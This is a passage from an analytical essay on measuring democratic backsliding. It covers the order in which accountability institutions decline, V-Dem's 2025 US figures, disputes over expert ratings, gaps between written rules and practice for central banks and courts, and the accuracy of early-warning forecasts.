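They expected diagonal accountability to weaken first, an idea they took from the political scientist Juan Linz, who described in 1978 how democracies had collapsed earlier in the century. In many of his cases, an anti-democratic movement grew violent, and a worried democratic government restricted the press and civil liberties to contain it. Emergency powers came next, and elections were the last to go.

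To infer an order, Sato and colleagues used pairwise domination analysis, a method from evolutionary biology. An invented episode with three indicators shows how it works:

| Stage | Parliament investigates | Press criticises the government | Right to vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

One indicator dominates another if its value is higher in more than half of the stages. Here the press dominates parliament because its value is higher in three of the five stages, and the right to vote dominates both. An indicator's score is the number of others that dominate it minus the number it dominates. A higher score means an earlier decline. Parliament scores 2, the press 0 and the right to vote −2. The analysis merges years in which nothing changed and counts stages instead of years, so that a slow episode doesn't outweigh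 a fast one.

Across the 69 episodes, horizontal accountability had the highest average score, followed by diagonal and then vertical. The right to vote came last. The groups overlap a good deal, however. For example, the indicator for harassment of journalists, which belongs to the diagonal group, was among the earliest to decline.

One weakness of the method is that it compares levels and only infers timing from them. If the invented country had a fourth indicator that stood at 1 in every stage, that indicator would get the same score as parliament, even though it never declined. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires a 2 on one scale to mean the same as a 2 on every other. That is hard to guarantee, since it is not obvious what it would mean for courts to be exactly as independent as the press is free. If experts tend to give legislatures lower marks than newspapers even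 in good years, horizontal accountability will seem to fall first.

The order also varied with time and place. In countries with more experience of democracy, diagonal accountability tended to decline earlier than elsewhere. Sato and colleagues suggest that leaders facing strong courts and well-run elections begin with easier targets such as journalists, academics and campaign groups. In episodes since 1994, horizontal and vertical accountability fell earlier than they had before, and diagonal accountability fell later. This fits a change in who weakens democracy. The governments Linz described were often fighting a movement in the streets, whereas leaders like Viktor Orbán won office first and could begin weakening the courts and parliament at once.

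Three indicators declined relatively early in the episodes that ended in breakdown: general oversight of the executive, investigations by the legislature, and the independence of the body that runs elections. Sato and colleagues say these may be essential warning signs. The evidence is thin because it rests on a comparison with only seven surviving democracies, and a few of the 31 indicators will differ by chance. The data also leave out democracies where a legislature stopped investigating for a few years and nothing worse followed.

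A later version, *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025), covers 63 episodes up to 2022 and finds the same overall order. Its list of main findings includes this order, its similarity in democracies that broke down and those that survived, and the later decline of diagonal accountability in recent decades, but not the three warning signs.

*Chains in Episodes of Democratization*, which takes a similar approach, finds that institutions related to elections and freedom of association most often develop early when countries become more democratic. Elections therefore tend to develop early and weaken late, as one would expect if they were the part of democracy that rulers find easiest to tolerate or hardest to do without.

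### The United States in 2025

V-Dem's figures for 2025 contain the largest one-year fall in the American record, which goes back to 1789. According to Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, the country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in the first year of Donald Trump's second term. It dropped from 20th to 51st place among 179 countries. The parts of the index fell by very different amounts:

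| Part of the index | Earlier score | Score in 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set by the legislature | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 | 29% |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 (2023) | 0.73 | 22% |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 (2023) | 0.82 | 13% |
| Limits set by the courts | 0.90 (2024) | 0.84 | 7% |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 (2024) | 0.91 | 3% |
| Quality of elections | No new score | No new score | – |

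Nord and colleagues generously round the first of these falls to a third, but it still took the limits set by Congress to their lowest level in over a century. On the original scale from 0 to 4, the experts' rating for oversight of the executive fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025, and their rating for investigations by Congress fell from 3.7 to 2.3.

Nord and colleagues support these ratings with counts. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them on minor matters. That is 4.6 orders per law, between the ratios for Germany in 1931 and 1932. The comparison is loose because a Weimar decree could replace a statute, while an American executive order directs federal agencies and normally can't. Trump also dismissed the independent inspectors general of at least 17 agencies, who had looked for misconduct inside the government.

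The ratings show that Congress did not check the president, but not whether it could have. Republicans controlled both houses, and many of them presumably liked what Trump was doing. If so, they let him use their power and can take it back. Spending is a better test of whether Congress could check him, because the administration repeatedly overrode Congress's decisions by cancelling or redirecting money it had already approved. Members could still object, but most would have had to defy a president popular with their own voters, which made the power hard to recover.

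The elections score needs even more care because, as Nord and colleagues explain, experts re-score most of the election indicators only in election years. They write that the electoral components "remain stable – for now", but the 2025 figure describes the election of November 2024, before Trump returned to office. It would have stayed the same even if the administration had spent all of 2025 preparing to rig the next vote. The administration demanded voter records from nearly every state, sued 24 that refused, and tried to change registration rules by executive order, though courts blocked many of the order's provisions. Experts will next score elections for 2026, the year of the midterms.

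In the American case, freedom of expression had already begun to slip in 2024, when Trump was a candidate threatening to take away broadcasters' licences. An early loss of free expression would fit what Sato and colleagues found for countries with long democratic experience. Congress's score fell the furthest, but that doesn't show that horizontal accountability fell first, and annual data are too coarse to separate changes that happened within months of each other.

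### Censorship is more common than weak oversight

Nord and colleagues count 44 countries in which autocratization was under way in 2025. For each one, they checked which indicators had fallen substantially since the episode began:

| Indicator | Kind of accountability | Countries where it had worsened |
|---|---|---|
| Government censorship of the media | Diagonal | 32 (73%) |
| Repression of civil society | Diagonal | 30 (68%) |
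| Independence of the election body | Vertical | 25 (57%) |
| Investigations by the legislature | Horizontal | 20 (45%) |
| Free and fair elections | Vertical | 20 (45%) |
| Oversight of the executive | Horizontal | 19 (43%) |

These figures seem to contradict the order that Sato and colleagues found. The 44 countries are at different stages, so an indicator that usually falls early should have fallen in more of them than one that usually falls late. But far more of them show worse censorship than weaker oversight. Sato and colleagues themselves cite an earlier comparison, by Hellmeier and colleagues, of the eight countries that declined most between 2010 and 2020. Governments in those countries also typically went after the media, universities and civil society before formal institutions.

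This is partly because the two studies cover different countries. Sato and colleagues looked only at episodes that began in democracies, while the 44 include countries that were already autocracies, such as Kuwait, where the emir suspended the elected assembly in 2024. Many of these autocracies had weak legislatures from the start, and a score of 1 can't fall by much.

The weakness in the domination method offers another explanation. If legislatures in declining democracies often start with lower scores than the media, domination analysis will place them early even when their scores hardly change, while a count of substantial falls will miss them. Both results could then come from the same data, and neither would settle whether rulers target the legislature or the media first. Settling that would require dating the first clear fall in each indicator, country by country. Until then, the late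 decline of voting rights and multiparty elections is the most dependable part of the sequence, and anyone watching for trouble should follow both the legislature and the media.

Elections can also disappear without any of this coming first. In a commentary in the 2026 report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators point to a recent fall in the number of countries run by elected officials. The fall largely reflects a return of coups and other violent takeovers, in countries such as Mali, Niger, Myanmar and Afghanistan. A coup removes the elected government on the first day, and its leaders can restrict the press later.

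### Why rulers keep elections

Elected leaders have good reasons to keep holding elections. Lührmann and Lindberg (2018) argue in *Keeping the Democratic Façade* that openly violating electoral rules has serious consequences for rulers. Obviously stolen elections set off the mass protests known as the colour revolutions, which brought down several post-communist governments. Foreign donors often make aid conditional on multiparty elections. When President Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia refused to accept his defeat in the 2016 election, neighbouring countries sent troops and he went into exile. Censoring a newspaper or harassing a campaign group rarely provokes such a response, and it may do as much to keep a ruler in office.

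Lührmann and Lindberg examined 62 episodes of democratic decline that began between 1900 and 2016. They recorded whether each leader came to power legally and how much the office's formal powers or term grew. Leaders who took power legally and then made at most minor formal changes account for one of the 17 episodes in the first wave (which ended with the Second World War), two of the 12 in the next wave, and about six in ten of the 33 since the early 1990s. The first two groups are small, but the change is too large to be an accident of coding. Someone who looked only at constitutions would have missed most of the recent cases.

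Legal methods of weakening a democracy also tend to be slow. On V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, Turkey's largest one-year fall between 2005 and 2016 was 7 points out of 100, and Russia's between 1994 and 2016 was 9 points. Germany's largest was 27 points, around Hitler's takeover. The United States fell by 10 points in 2025, even without a new score for its elections, which was fast for a country where nobody had seized power by force. V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset every year, so figures from different editions are only roughly comparable.

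Rulers keep holding elections partly because foreign governments care whether they do, and that reason could weaken. The United States ended more than 90% of USAID's contracts in early 2025, and a ruler who no longer receives aid has less to lose by cancelling a vote.

### Is the decline real?

All of these findings depend on experts' judgment. In 2024, Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, asked whether the experts might be wrong. News coverage of threatened democracies had grown a great deal, and they suspected that it had made experts judge the same behaviour more harshly than before. This is exactly the kind of shared drift that V-Dem's model can't remove. They therefore looked for things that people can count without much judgment:

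| What Little and Meng counted | Worldwide trend |
|---|---|
| Elections that the ruling party lost | No clear change since about 2000 |
| Winners' share of votes and seats | Slightly falling |
| Attempts to evade term limits, 2000–2018 | No clear change (60 attempts in 234 cases) |
| Journalists in jail | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered | Falling since about 2008 |

Their index combines twelve such measures, mostly about elections. In 2020 it was close to its highest level ever, while the expert-based indices had fallen modestly.

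Little and Meng accept that democracy has declined in some countries, including Hungary and Venezuela. They also accept that leaders might have moved to subtler methods, such as censoring the press and packing electoral commissions, but they reasonably point out that rulers use these methods to stay in power. If the methods had spread and were working, ruling parties should be winning more often, and they aren't.

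A flat rate of defeats is weak evidence, however, because the rate also depends on how much voters want a change. Suppose ruling parties lost 30% of elections in 2000, when most contests were fair. Suppose voters have since become angrier, and fair elections would now remove 40% of governments. If censorship and biased rules save a quarter of those governments, ruling parties will still lose 30% of the time. Nobody has shown that this happened. The flat rate counts against a large worldwide decline, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

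Knutsen and colleagues, a team of V-Dem researchers, replied that general pessimism should lower every score in every country. But between 2012 and 2022, electoral democracy clearly declined in 32 countries, improved in 11 and showed no significant change in more than 100. Ratings for elections were the least likely to fall, while those for censorship and the repression of civil society fell most often. Scores in different countries also moved together no more than they had before. This evidence makes a uniform bias unlikely, but it is weaker against a selective one, because alarming newspaper articles also tend to be about censorship and threats to civil society.

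They also checked whether experts had revised their old ratings, which they are allowed to do. If experts had become gloomier, some of them should have gone back and lowered their earlier scores. Fewer than 1.4% changed any earlier score from 2019 onwards, and those who did were not systematically more pessimistic. This test is less convincing, because an expert who fills in the form for the latest year may never look at the old answers, and could become much stricter without revising anything.

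Researchers at Bright Line Watch, which regularly surveys American political scientists about US democracy, made a more direct comparison in 2024. If pessimism spreads through public debate about backsliding, the experts most involved in that debate should give the lowest ratings. But those who answered the surveys most often, those who had also worked as V-Dem experts, and those who complained about American democracy on Twitter were no more pessimistic than the rest. The researchers noted that this was not a direct test of Little and Meng's theory, since all the experts could have become more pessimistic by the same amount. The comparison also covered only the United States.

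Knutsen and colleagues' criticism of the alternative index was better supported. One of its measures ranks the competitiveness of legislatures on seven levels, and the first five all describe countries where the opposition has no seats. A government can therefore do a great deal of damage while its country stays at the top level. Term limits are also hard to interpret as a measure. Rafael Correa removed them in Ecuador to seek a third term, but Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted them in Turkey while concentrating power in his own hands. The data are also incomplete, with at least a quarter of the measures missing in 43% of cases.

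The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Both accept that some countries have declined badly, that most have not changed much, and that the worldwide average has fallen only slightly when every country counts equally. Reports of a dramatic global decline usually weight countries by population, which gives India and the United States a large effect. The principal investigators who wrote the commentary in the 2026 report had all signed the reply to Little and Meng, and they consider some of the report's conclusions overstated. They note that Liberal Democracy Index scores did not change by a statistically significant amount in 175 of 179 countries between 2024 and 2025. They don't dispute the American fall, which they call the big story. *Unity makes strength* (Panzano and Tomini, 2026) likewise describes a widespread decline, mainly in the non-electoral parts of democracy, without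 a matching rise in the number of democracies that collapse.

### Signs that a ruler can preserve

The most useful idea in this dispute is that rulers can respond to measurement. Knutsen and colleagues argue that successful autocratizers avoid blatant, easily documented acts, so counts of such acts become less informative over time. They give the example of a test for electoral fraud that looks for the digits people tend to favour when they invent vote totals. Once researchers published the test, officials who wanted to cheat could choose their digits at random, so a clean result after that date is weaker evidence of an honest count than one before it.

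Foreign observers can easily check how many elections a country holds, whether opposition parties are on the ballot and whether term limits exist, so a ruler who depends on foreign approval has most reason to keep these in order. The figures on journalists may show this kind of adjustment, since a shift from murder to jail is what we would expect if governments were learning to use the law. Murdering a reporter causes a scandal anywhere, while a conviction for tax evasion or insulting the state looks like the ordinary work of a court. Little and Meng offer other explanations, including that autocrats have become milder.

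Some observable signs can also be out of date without anyone manipulating them. In November 2024 the party that held the American presidency lost the election and accepted the result. Little and Meng's method carries the latest election result forward for up to six years, so by that measure the United States looked healthy throughout 2025. V-Dem's election score could not change that year either.

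Observable signs are still useful. If a fall in them counts as evidence of decline, and the absence of a fall counts as evidence of clever rulers, no evidence could show that a democracy is healthy. Little and Meng are right that people who believe in a hidden decline need more support for it than the fact that it is hidden. They could predict which countable things should change. If Congress has stopped checking the president, for example, its committees should send the executive fewer subpoenas than they did in earlier periods when one party controlled both branches, and the Senate should reject fewer nominees. A government could try to fake these signs too, but it would have to let some investigations go ahead and lose some votes.

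## Can the gap between written rules and practice be measured?

A government that cares about its reputation can pressure judges and central bankers while keeping the laws that protect them. Researchers try to detect this by giving one score to the written rule (de jure) and another to actual practice (de facto), then comparing the two.

Suppose a country has an audit office that checks government spending. A researcher scores the office's legal protection from 0 to 10, giving points for rules such as a fixed term for the chief auditor. The researcher also scores practice from 0 to 10, based on things like whether chief auditors finish their terms and whether ministries hand over their accounts.

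| Year | What happened | Written score | Practice score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | The law and the office are both weak | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 | A new law gives the auditor a fixed term | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 2020 | Ministries have stopped handing over accounts | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 2025 | The government has repealed the protections | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The new law widens the gap from 1 to 5, although the office's power in practice stays the same. The office loses power between 2015 and 2020, when practice gets worse under an unchanged law, but this adds only 2 points to the gap. By 2025 the gap has closed, and the office is still weak. Because a good law can widen the gap and a bad one can close it, anyone who publishes the gap should also publish the scores for law and practice.

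### Central banks and their governors

A central bank issues a country's money and usually sets its interest rates. Many governments promise not to interfere, because politicians facing an election are tempted to demand low rates, which help employment for a while but tend to raise prices later.

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, compared central banks' legal independence with practice in up to 72 countries. They scored each country's central bank law from 0 to 1 on 16 items. For example, a law that gives the governor a term of more than eight years scores 1, and one that sets a four-year term scores 0.25. Other items cover who settles policy disputes and how much the bank may lend to the government. To measure practice, they counted how often each bank changed its governor between 1950 and 1989.

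The law was almost no guide to practice, with a rank correlation of 0.000 between the legal score and the turnover of governors. Industrial and developing countries had nearly the same median legal score (0.33 and 0.34), but more than half of the developing countries replaced their governors faster than any industrial country did. In Argentina the legal term was four years, but by custom the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and the average governor lasted about a year.

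Cukierman and colleagues then tested whether the legal score or the turnover of governors better predicted inflation. Industrial countries with stronger laws had lower inflation, while turnover there predicted little. In developing countries, the legal score did not predict inflation, but faster turnover was associated with higher inflation. Some of that association arises because governments blame governors for rising prices and replace them, but turnover in one decade also predicted inflation in the next.

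They also tried a direct measure of the gap, dividing the average time governors served by the legal term. On its own, this ratio gave results similar to those for turnover, but it added nothing when they used both together. This is a problem for gap measures in general, because it means that knowing the legal term added nothing useful to knowing how long governors actually served. The written rule still matters for detecting hollowing, because without it nobody could tell whether an institution had kept its formal authority.

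A central bank governor may stay in office long because they obey the government, so low turnover doesn't prove that the bank is independent. Iceland changed its governor once in 29 years, the lowest turnover rate of all, and had the highest inflation of the industrial countries. Arthur Burns chaired the US Federal Reserve for eight years in the 1970s, and President Richard Nixon pressed him to keep interest rates low before the 1972 election. Burns kept his job, so turnover data show nothing unusual for those years.

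Later researchers have therefore tried to measure political pressure directly. Binder (2019), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, collected reports of politicians pressuring central banks and found at least one since 2010 for 39% of the banks in the sample. More than 90% of the pressure was for looser monetary policy, and its frequency was unrelated to the legal scores. *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* uses machine learning to classify more than 9,000 analysts' reports and finds that populist politicians are more likely than others to pressure the central bank publicly and to get concessions on interest rates. Both measures depend on someone noticing and reporting the pressure, so they may miss private telephone calls.

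Another approach is to ask why a central bank governor was replaced. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, traced the political motives behind 132 changes of governor in 28 economies since 2000. Inflation was higher and more volatile under governors whose appointments were politically motivated. Examining motives is more informative than only counting changes, but somebody has to judge the motive, and a government can usually give a respectable reason for its choice.

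Scores for the legal independence of central banks have kept rising. According to a summary from the Frankfurt research institute IMFS (2026), reforms of central bank law after 2016 increased independence in 35 cases and reduced it in only 7. Legal data are also easier to find and far more complete than data on practice, but they are less likely to reveal a loss of power. *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2025) has legal data for 192 countries from 1970 to 2023.

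### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

On 25 August 2025 President Trump announced that he was firing Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors on the Federal Reserve's board. He accused her of making false statements on mortgage applications in 2021, before she joined the board, and she denies the accusation. Her term runs until 2038, and the law allows a president to remove a governor only "for cause". No president had tried to fire one in the Fed's 111-year history. Trump had repeatedly demanded that the Fed lower interest rates.

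Cook sued, and the courts have so far kept her in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the rulings. A district court blocked the removal on 9 September 2025, partly because it thought "cause" could not rest purely on conduct before she took office. An appeals court let that order stand six days later. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court also let it stand, by five votes to four, on the narrow ground that Trump had given Cook no proper notice or chance to respond. The Court did not decide whether the mortgage allegations would be a good enough reason to remove her.

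A footnote in the ruling left Trump free to try again with a fairer procedure. In October the White House set up a committee of inquiry of Trump's chief economic adviser and two other officials he had chosen. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that Cook's lawyer called it a façade for a decision already made, and that Cook declined in November to appear. The hearing is now due on 14 December, according to EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026).

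Turnover data would miss all of this because Cukierman and colleagues count only changes of the bank's chief executive. Even a successful removal of Cook would not appear, and no count of departures includes a failed attempt. Their method would record that Kevin Warsh followed Jerome Powell as chair in 2026, after Powell had served for about eight years. One change in eight years is a rate of 0.125, close to the American average of 0.13 for 1950 to 1989. The method would also miss the Justice Department's attempt to investigate Powell over his testimony about a building renovation. A judge threw out the subpoenas and the department later dropped the case (Rugaber, 2026, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*). Turnover data would show a president firing one chair after another, but the interference would already be obvious by then.

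A legal index would also have missed the dispute in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). The government argued that courts could not review the president's reasons for dismissing a Federal Reserve governor, and that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness was reason enough. The Supreme Court majority held that accepting any of the government's main arguments would in effect let presidents dismiss governors at will. If the Court had accepted one, the statute's wording would have stayed the same, and so would a score based on it. Even a researcher who noticed the change would have lowered the 1992 index by only about 0.04, because dismissal is one of four items in a group that makes up a fifth of the total.

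The majority also described how the threat of dismissal could influence governors who stay in office. If a governor could lose the job over any alleged misstep, the threat would "weigh on him as he decided what to say and how to vote". SUERF's *Populism and central bank independence* makes a similar point about central banks in general: the same governor can stay in place while resisting pressure becomes politically riskier. Outsiders cannot tell whether any governor has changed a vote because of what happened to Cook.

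On the day of the Cook ruling, the Court also decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, about a member of the Federal Trade Commission whom Trump had fired despite a similar legal protection. The Court held that the protection was unconstitutional. This closed the gap between the written rule and practice by removing the rule, but the gap score doesn't help decide between the ruling's supporters and opponents. Supporters can say that an elected president gained power over unelected officials. Opponents can reply that an elected Congress had chosen to protect those officials, and that the power it gave up went to a single person.

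### Independent courts on paper

In 2003, the German economists Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt measured both written rules and practice for countries' highest courts. Their index of written rules covers 12 features of the law in 75 countries, such as how judges are chosen and how long they serve. Their index of practice covers eight items in 66 countries, including whether judges served their full terms, whether their salaries kept up with inflation, how often governments changed the number of judges, and whether other branches of government carried out the courts' decisions.

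Feld and Voigt then compared both indices with economic growth in 57 countries. Countries whose courts were independent in practice grew faster, but independence on paper made no visible difference. Growth might partly explain the courts' independence in practice, since governments have fewer reasons to quarrel with judges during a boom.

Another advantage of the practice items is that most of them are close to counts. The item on the number of judges would have picked up Fidesz's enlargement of Hungary's Constitutional Court, but it can't distinguish court-packing from adding judges to relieve an overworked court.

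Researchers have disagreed about whether legal protection leads judges to act independently, with some finding no relationship and others a close one. James Melton and Tom Ginsburg suggested in 2014 that the findings conflict because most protections do little individually. Of the six kinds they examined, only the rules on choosing and removing judges made a difference in practice, and they worked in combination. That makes sense, because a judge who is hard to remove is no obstacle to a government that chose the judge for loyalty. A constitutional clause declaring the courts independent, which is easy for a government to write, had no detectable effect.

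Jerg Gutmann and Stefan Voigt reported in 2020 that European Union member states with stronger legal safeguards for judicial independence tended to have courts that their own citizens considered less independent. The safeguards are unlikely to be the cause. Countries with a history of political interference have more reason to write detailed protections, and several former communist states did so while preparing to join the EU. Countries where ministers have left judges alone for generations may never have written any. The size of the gap between rules and practice may therefore reflect how worried a country once was about its courts rather than how much power they are losing now.

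### Rights that exist only in the constitution

North Korea's constitution guarantees freedom of speech, of the press and of assembly. Australia's constitution contains few rights, and the country has no national bill of rights, but Australians can criticise their government freely. The legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg built a classification around this contrast in *Sham Constitutions* (2013). They compared more than a dozen constitutional rights with governments' actual behaviour between 1981 and 2010, and sorted constitutions into four kinds:

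| | Rights respected in practice | Rights violated in practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Many rights promised** | Strong | Sham |
| **Few rights promised** | Modest | Weak |

Law and Versteeg measured how badly governments broke their promises, so a government that promised nothing could not score badly. A dictator whose constitution promises little may therefore look more honest than an equally brutal one whose constitution promises a lot. That is reasonable for a measure of hypocrisy, but a reader could easily mistake the scores for a measure of freedom.

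Versteeg and Adam Chilton later studied whether putting a right in a constitution changes what happens in practice. In 2015 they found no evidence that constitutional bans on torture had reduced torture. A year later they compared several political rights across 194 countries and found that the effective ones were those people exercise through organisations, such as the right to form a political party or a trade union. A party has members, money and lawyers, and it will fight for the rule that allows it to exist. An individual right such as free speech has no comparable group behind it. Written rules thus seem to matter more when they give power to people who can defend them. Acemoglu and Robinson used the same reasoning to explain why an elite might extend the vote.

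The Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database, which Gutmann, Voigt and Katarzyna Metelska-Szaniawska introduced in 2024, covers 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. It compares what constitutions require with measures of practice in four areas: property rights and the rule of law, political rights, civil rights, and basic human rights. Compliance rose over the long run, mostly around 1990, when the Cold War ended. It was highest in democracies and lowest in military dictatorships. Compliance was also better where the constitution allowed a leader who broke the rules to be dismissed, although countries that already respected their rules may have been more willing to write such a clause.

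However, a government that can amend the constitution at will, as Fidesz could in Hungary, has little need to break it. It may score almost perfectly on compliance while removing every check on its power. Its practice scores should still fall, though many of them depend on expert judgment.

### Copying the look of a capable institution

The development researchers Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock call it isomorphic mimicry when an organisation copies the outward form of a capable one but cannot do the same work. They borrow the idea from biology, where some harmless snakes avoid predators because their coloured bands resemble those of the venomous coral snake. A ministry can similarly receive money and approval for adopting a modern procurement law, an anti-corruption commission and a strategic plan.

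Mimicry can happen without dishonesty. Donors and foreign experts find it hard to judge whether a tax office treats people fairly but easy to check whether it has a code of conduct, so officials who want funding will write one. Staff who try to solve the actual problem take a risk, because their solution may look nothing like what donors expect. Global Integrity, an American organisation that scored laws and their enforcement separately, once gave Uganda's anti-corruption laws nearly full marks and their enforcement much lower ones. Rules requiring human oversight of AI could easily be strong on paper and weakly enforced too.

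An institution that began as an imitation of a powerful one, like Peru's Constitutional Tribunal under Fujimori, may have the same gap between law and practice as a court that once had power. A researcher could distinguish the two only by their earlier scores.

Empty promises can also help people their authors never meant to help. On 5 December 1965, a small group gathered in Pushkin Square in Moscow with banners asking the Soviet government to respect its own constitution. The police quickly broke up the demonstration, but for the next two decades Soviet dissidents went on citing the state's own laws against it. They could not have made that argument if the government had closed the gap between law and practice by deleting the promises.

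### Reading a change in the gap

How the gap changes is usually more informative than how large it is, partly because its size depends on where the researcher set the two scales. An 8 for an audit law may not mean the same as an 8 for audit practice. Suppose a stricter researcher takes one point off every practice score in the invented example. The gap becomes 6 instead of 5 in 2015 and 8 instead of 7 in 2020, but it still grows by 2. If scoring became stricter or more lenient between those years, the measured change would be distorted, so researchers also need some practice measures that leave little room for judgment.

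Long-standing gaps are also poor warnings. Cukierman and colleagues' figures for the number of changes of governor per year show the difference between a bad situation and a worsening one:

| Country | 1950–59 | 1960–71 | 1972–79 | 1980–89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0.71 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Chile | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| United States | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

In the 1980s, central bank governors in both Argentina and Chile had short tenures. Argentine governors had been leaving after about a year for decades, and everyone who dealt with the bank knew it. In Chile, however, the average tenure had fallen from five years to fifteen months. A Chilean observer would have had reason to ask why, although a military coup in the middle of the period explained much of the change.

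The American row shows how small numbers can mislead. The rate tripled in the 1970s because the chair changed twice in eight years. President Carter replaced Burns in 1978, and in 1979 moved Burns's successor, William Miller, to the Treasury. The next chair, Paul Volcker, raised interest rates to painfully high levels and stayed until 1987, so the figures had risen just before the bank showed how independent it could be. A rise like this becomes worrying when other measures of practice worsen while the law stays the same. For a central bank, these could include early departures from the whole board, attempted dismissals, and investigations of officials who had resisted the government.

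## How reliable are early warnings, and would people act on them?

All indicators produce some false alarms and miss some real events, and forecasters can measure how often. For example, reading the rapid turnover at the Federal Reserve in the 1970s as a sign of lost independence would have been a false alarm. Even a correct warning may be useless if nobody believes it or if the people who do can no longer change anything.

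### Why most alarms are false

Suppose researchers have records for 1,000 country-years, each covering one country for one year, and 30 of them include a serious attack on an institution. Their detector flags 80% of the years with an attack and 10% of the years without one.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Quiet year | 97 | 873 | 970 |
| Total | 121 | 879 | 1,000 |

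Only 24 of the 121 alarms, or 20%, are true. Quiet years outnumber years with an attack 32 to 1, so even a modest error rate in quiet years produces far more false alarms than true ones. For half of its alarms to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about 2.5% of quiet years.

The alarm is still informative, because it raises the estimated chance of an attack from 3% to 20%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to 0.7%. Whether a one-in-five chance justifies a response depends on the expense and harm of responding to a false alarm. Sending election observers to five countries to reach the one in trouble seems sensible. Banning a political party on the same evidence would be wrong four times out of five, and each wrongful ban would damage the democracy it was meant to protect.

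Forecasters usually report two measures of accuracy. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with an event gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one without an event. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1, but the measure doesn't account for how rare events are. Average precision is roughly the share of alarms that are true, averaged over stricter and looser settings of the detector, so it reflects how rare events are. Guessing scores about the share of cases with an event, which would be 0.03 in the example.

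### Forecasting from newspaper headlines

*Semantic Similarity Measures in Newspaper Text* (Vassallo, Philipp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses news from more than 170 countries to detect coups, leaders' evasion of term limits and attacks on the courts. A language model turns each headline into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that headlines with similar meanings get similar numbers. The researchers use these numbers to score how similar each headline is to a few example headlines for each kind of event. "Soldiers detain president after unrest" scores as similar to "Military seizes power" although the two share no words. If a country's scores are unusually high in a given month, the system flags a possible event for a person to check.

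This first step is nowcasting, which means detecting what is happening now. The Barcelona School of Economics' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time* describes a nowcasting system trained on data up to 2014 and tested on later data up to October 2025. The system did better than methods that search for fixed lists of words, which is especially useful for detecting attacks on courts, because journalists have no standard vocabulary for such attacks.

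The second step estimates the risk of an event over the next 12 months. It combines the news with each country's history, V-Dem scores and economic data. For every month from January 2010 to March 2025, the researchers made a forecast using only earlier data and then compared it with what happened. One of them, Vassallo (2026), in *Forecasting and Nowcasting with Text as Data*, gives the results:

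| Event | ROC-AUC | ROC-AUC after training on other events too | Average precision | Average precision after training on other events too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Term-limit evasion | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Weakening of the courts | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The model ranks a month before an event above a quiet month more than three times out of four, but at most settings most of its alarms would be false. Its precision may be higher for attacks on courts than for coups only because those attacks are more common, not because they are easier to predict. Vassallo compares the task to finding a needle in a haystack and expects that people will still have to check the events. The gains from training on several kinds of event are at most 0.02. He thinks they point towards a general measure of institutional fragility, but they are too small to show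 that one exists.

Accuracy also falls on what Vassallo labels hard cases, presumably countries with no recent history of such events. For the courts, ROC-AUC drops from 0.78 to 0.68. This matters because most people already expect that a country with several recent coups might have another. An early warning is most useful before the first attack on a court that people thought was safe.

Any warning system based on news also depends on what journalists can publish. If a government censors the press before it moves against the courts, domestic headlines may become calmer as the danger grows, although foreign reporting will make up for some of this. The three events are also all fairly visible, whereas the press may never report that ministries have quietly stopped giving their accounts to an auditor.

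Even so, weak forecasts can be worth having when the harm is large. The Barcelona School of Economics reports that income per person is about 10 to 14% lower (10 to 15 log points) within a decade of a coup. A government or aid agency could reasonably spend some money on a one-in-five chance of preventing that.

### How V-Dem's forecasts turned out

An earlier project used V-Dem's data to forecast adverse regime transitions, which are falls from one category of government to a lower one. The categories, from top to bottom, are liberal democracy, electoral democracy, electoral autocracy (which holds multiparty elections that are not free and fair) and closed autocracy. The forecasters estimated each country's risk over two years by averaging the predictions of three machine-learning models that could use more than 400 variables. V-Dem's *V-Forecast* reports a ROC-AUC of 0.85 in test forecasts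 for 2010 to 2019. On a measure close to average precision, the models scored 0.45, compared with 0.04 for guessing. These results are better than the Barcelona ones, but the projects predict different events over different periods, so they don't show which method is superior.

Morgan, Beger and Glynn (2019) reconstructed the forecast they would have made for 2017 and 2018. Of the ten countries they ranked most at risk, five fell to a lower category. They had expected three, and ten countries picked at random would have included about one that fell. But 14 countries fell in all, so nine were outside the top ten.

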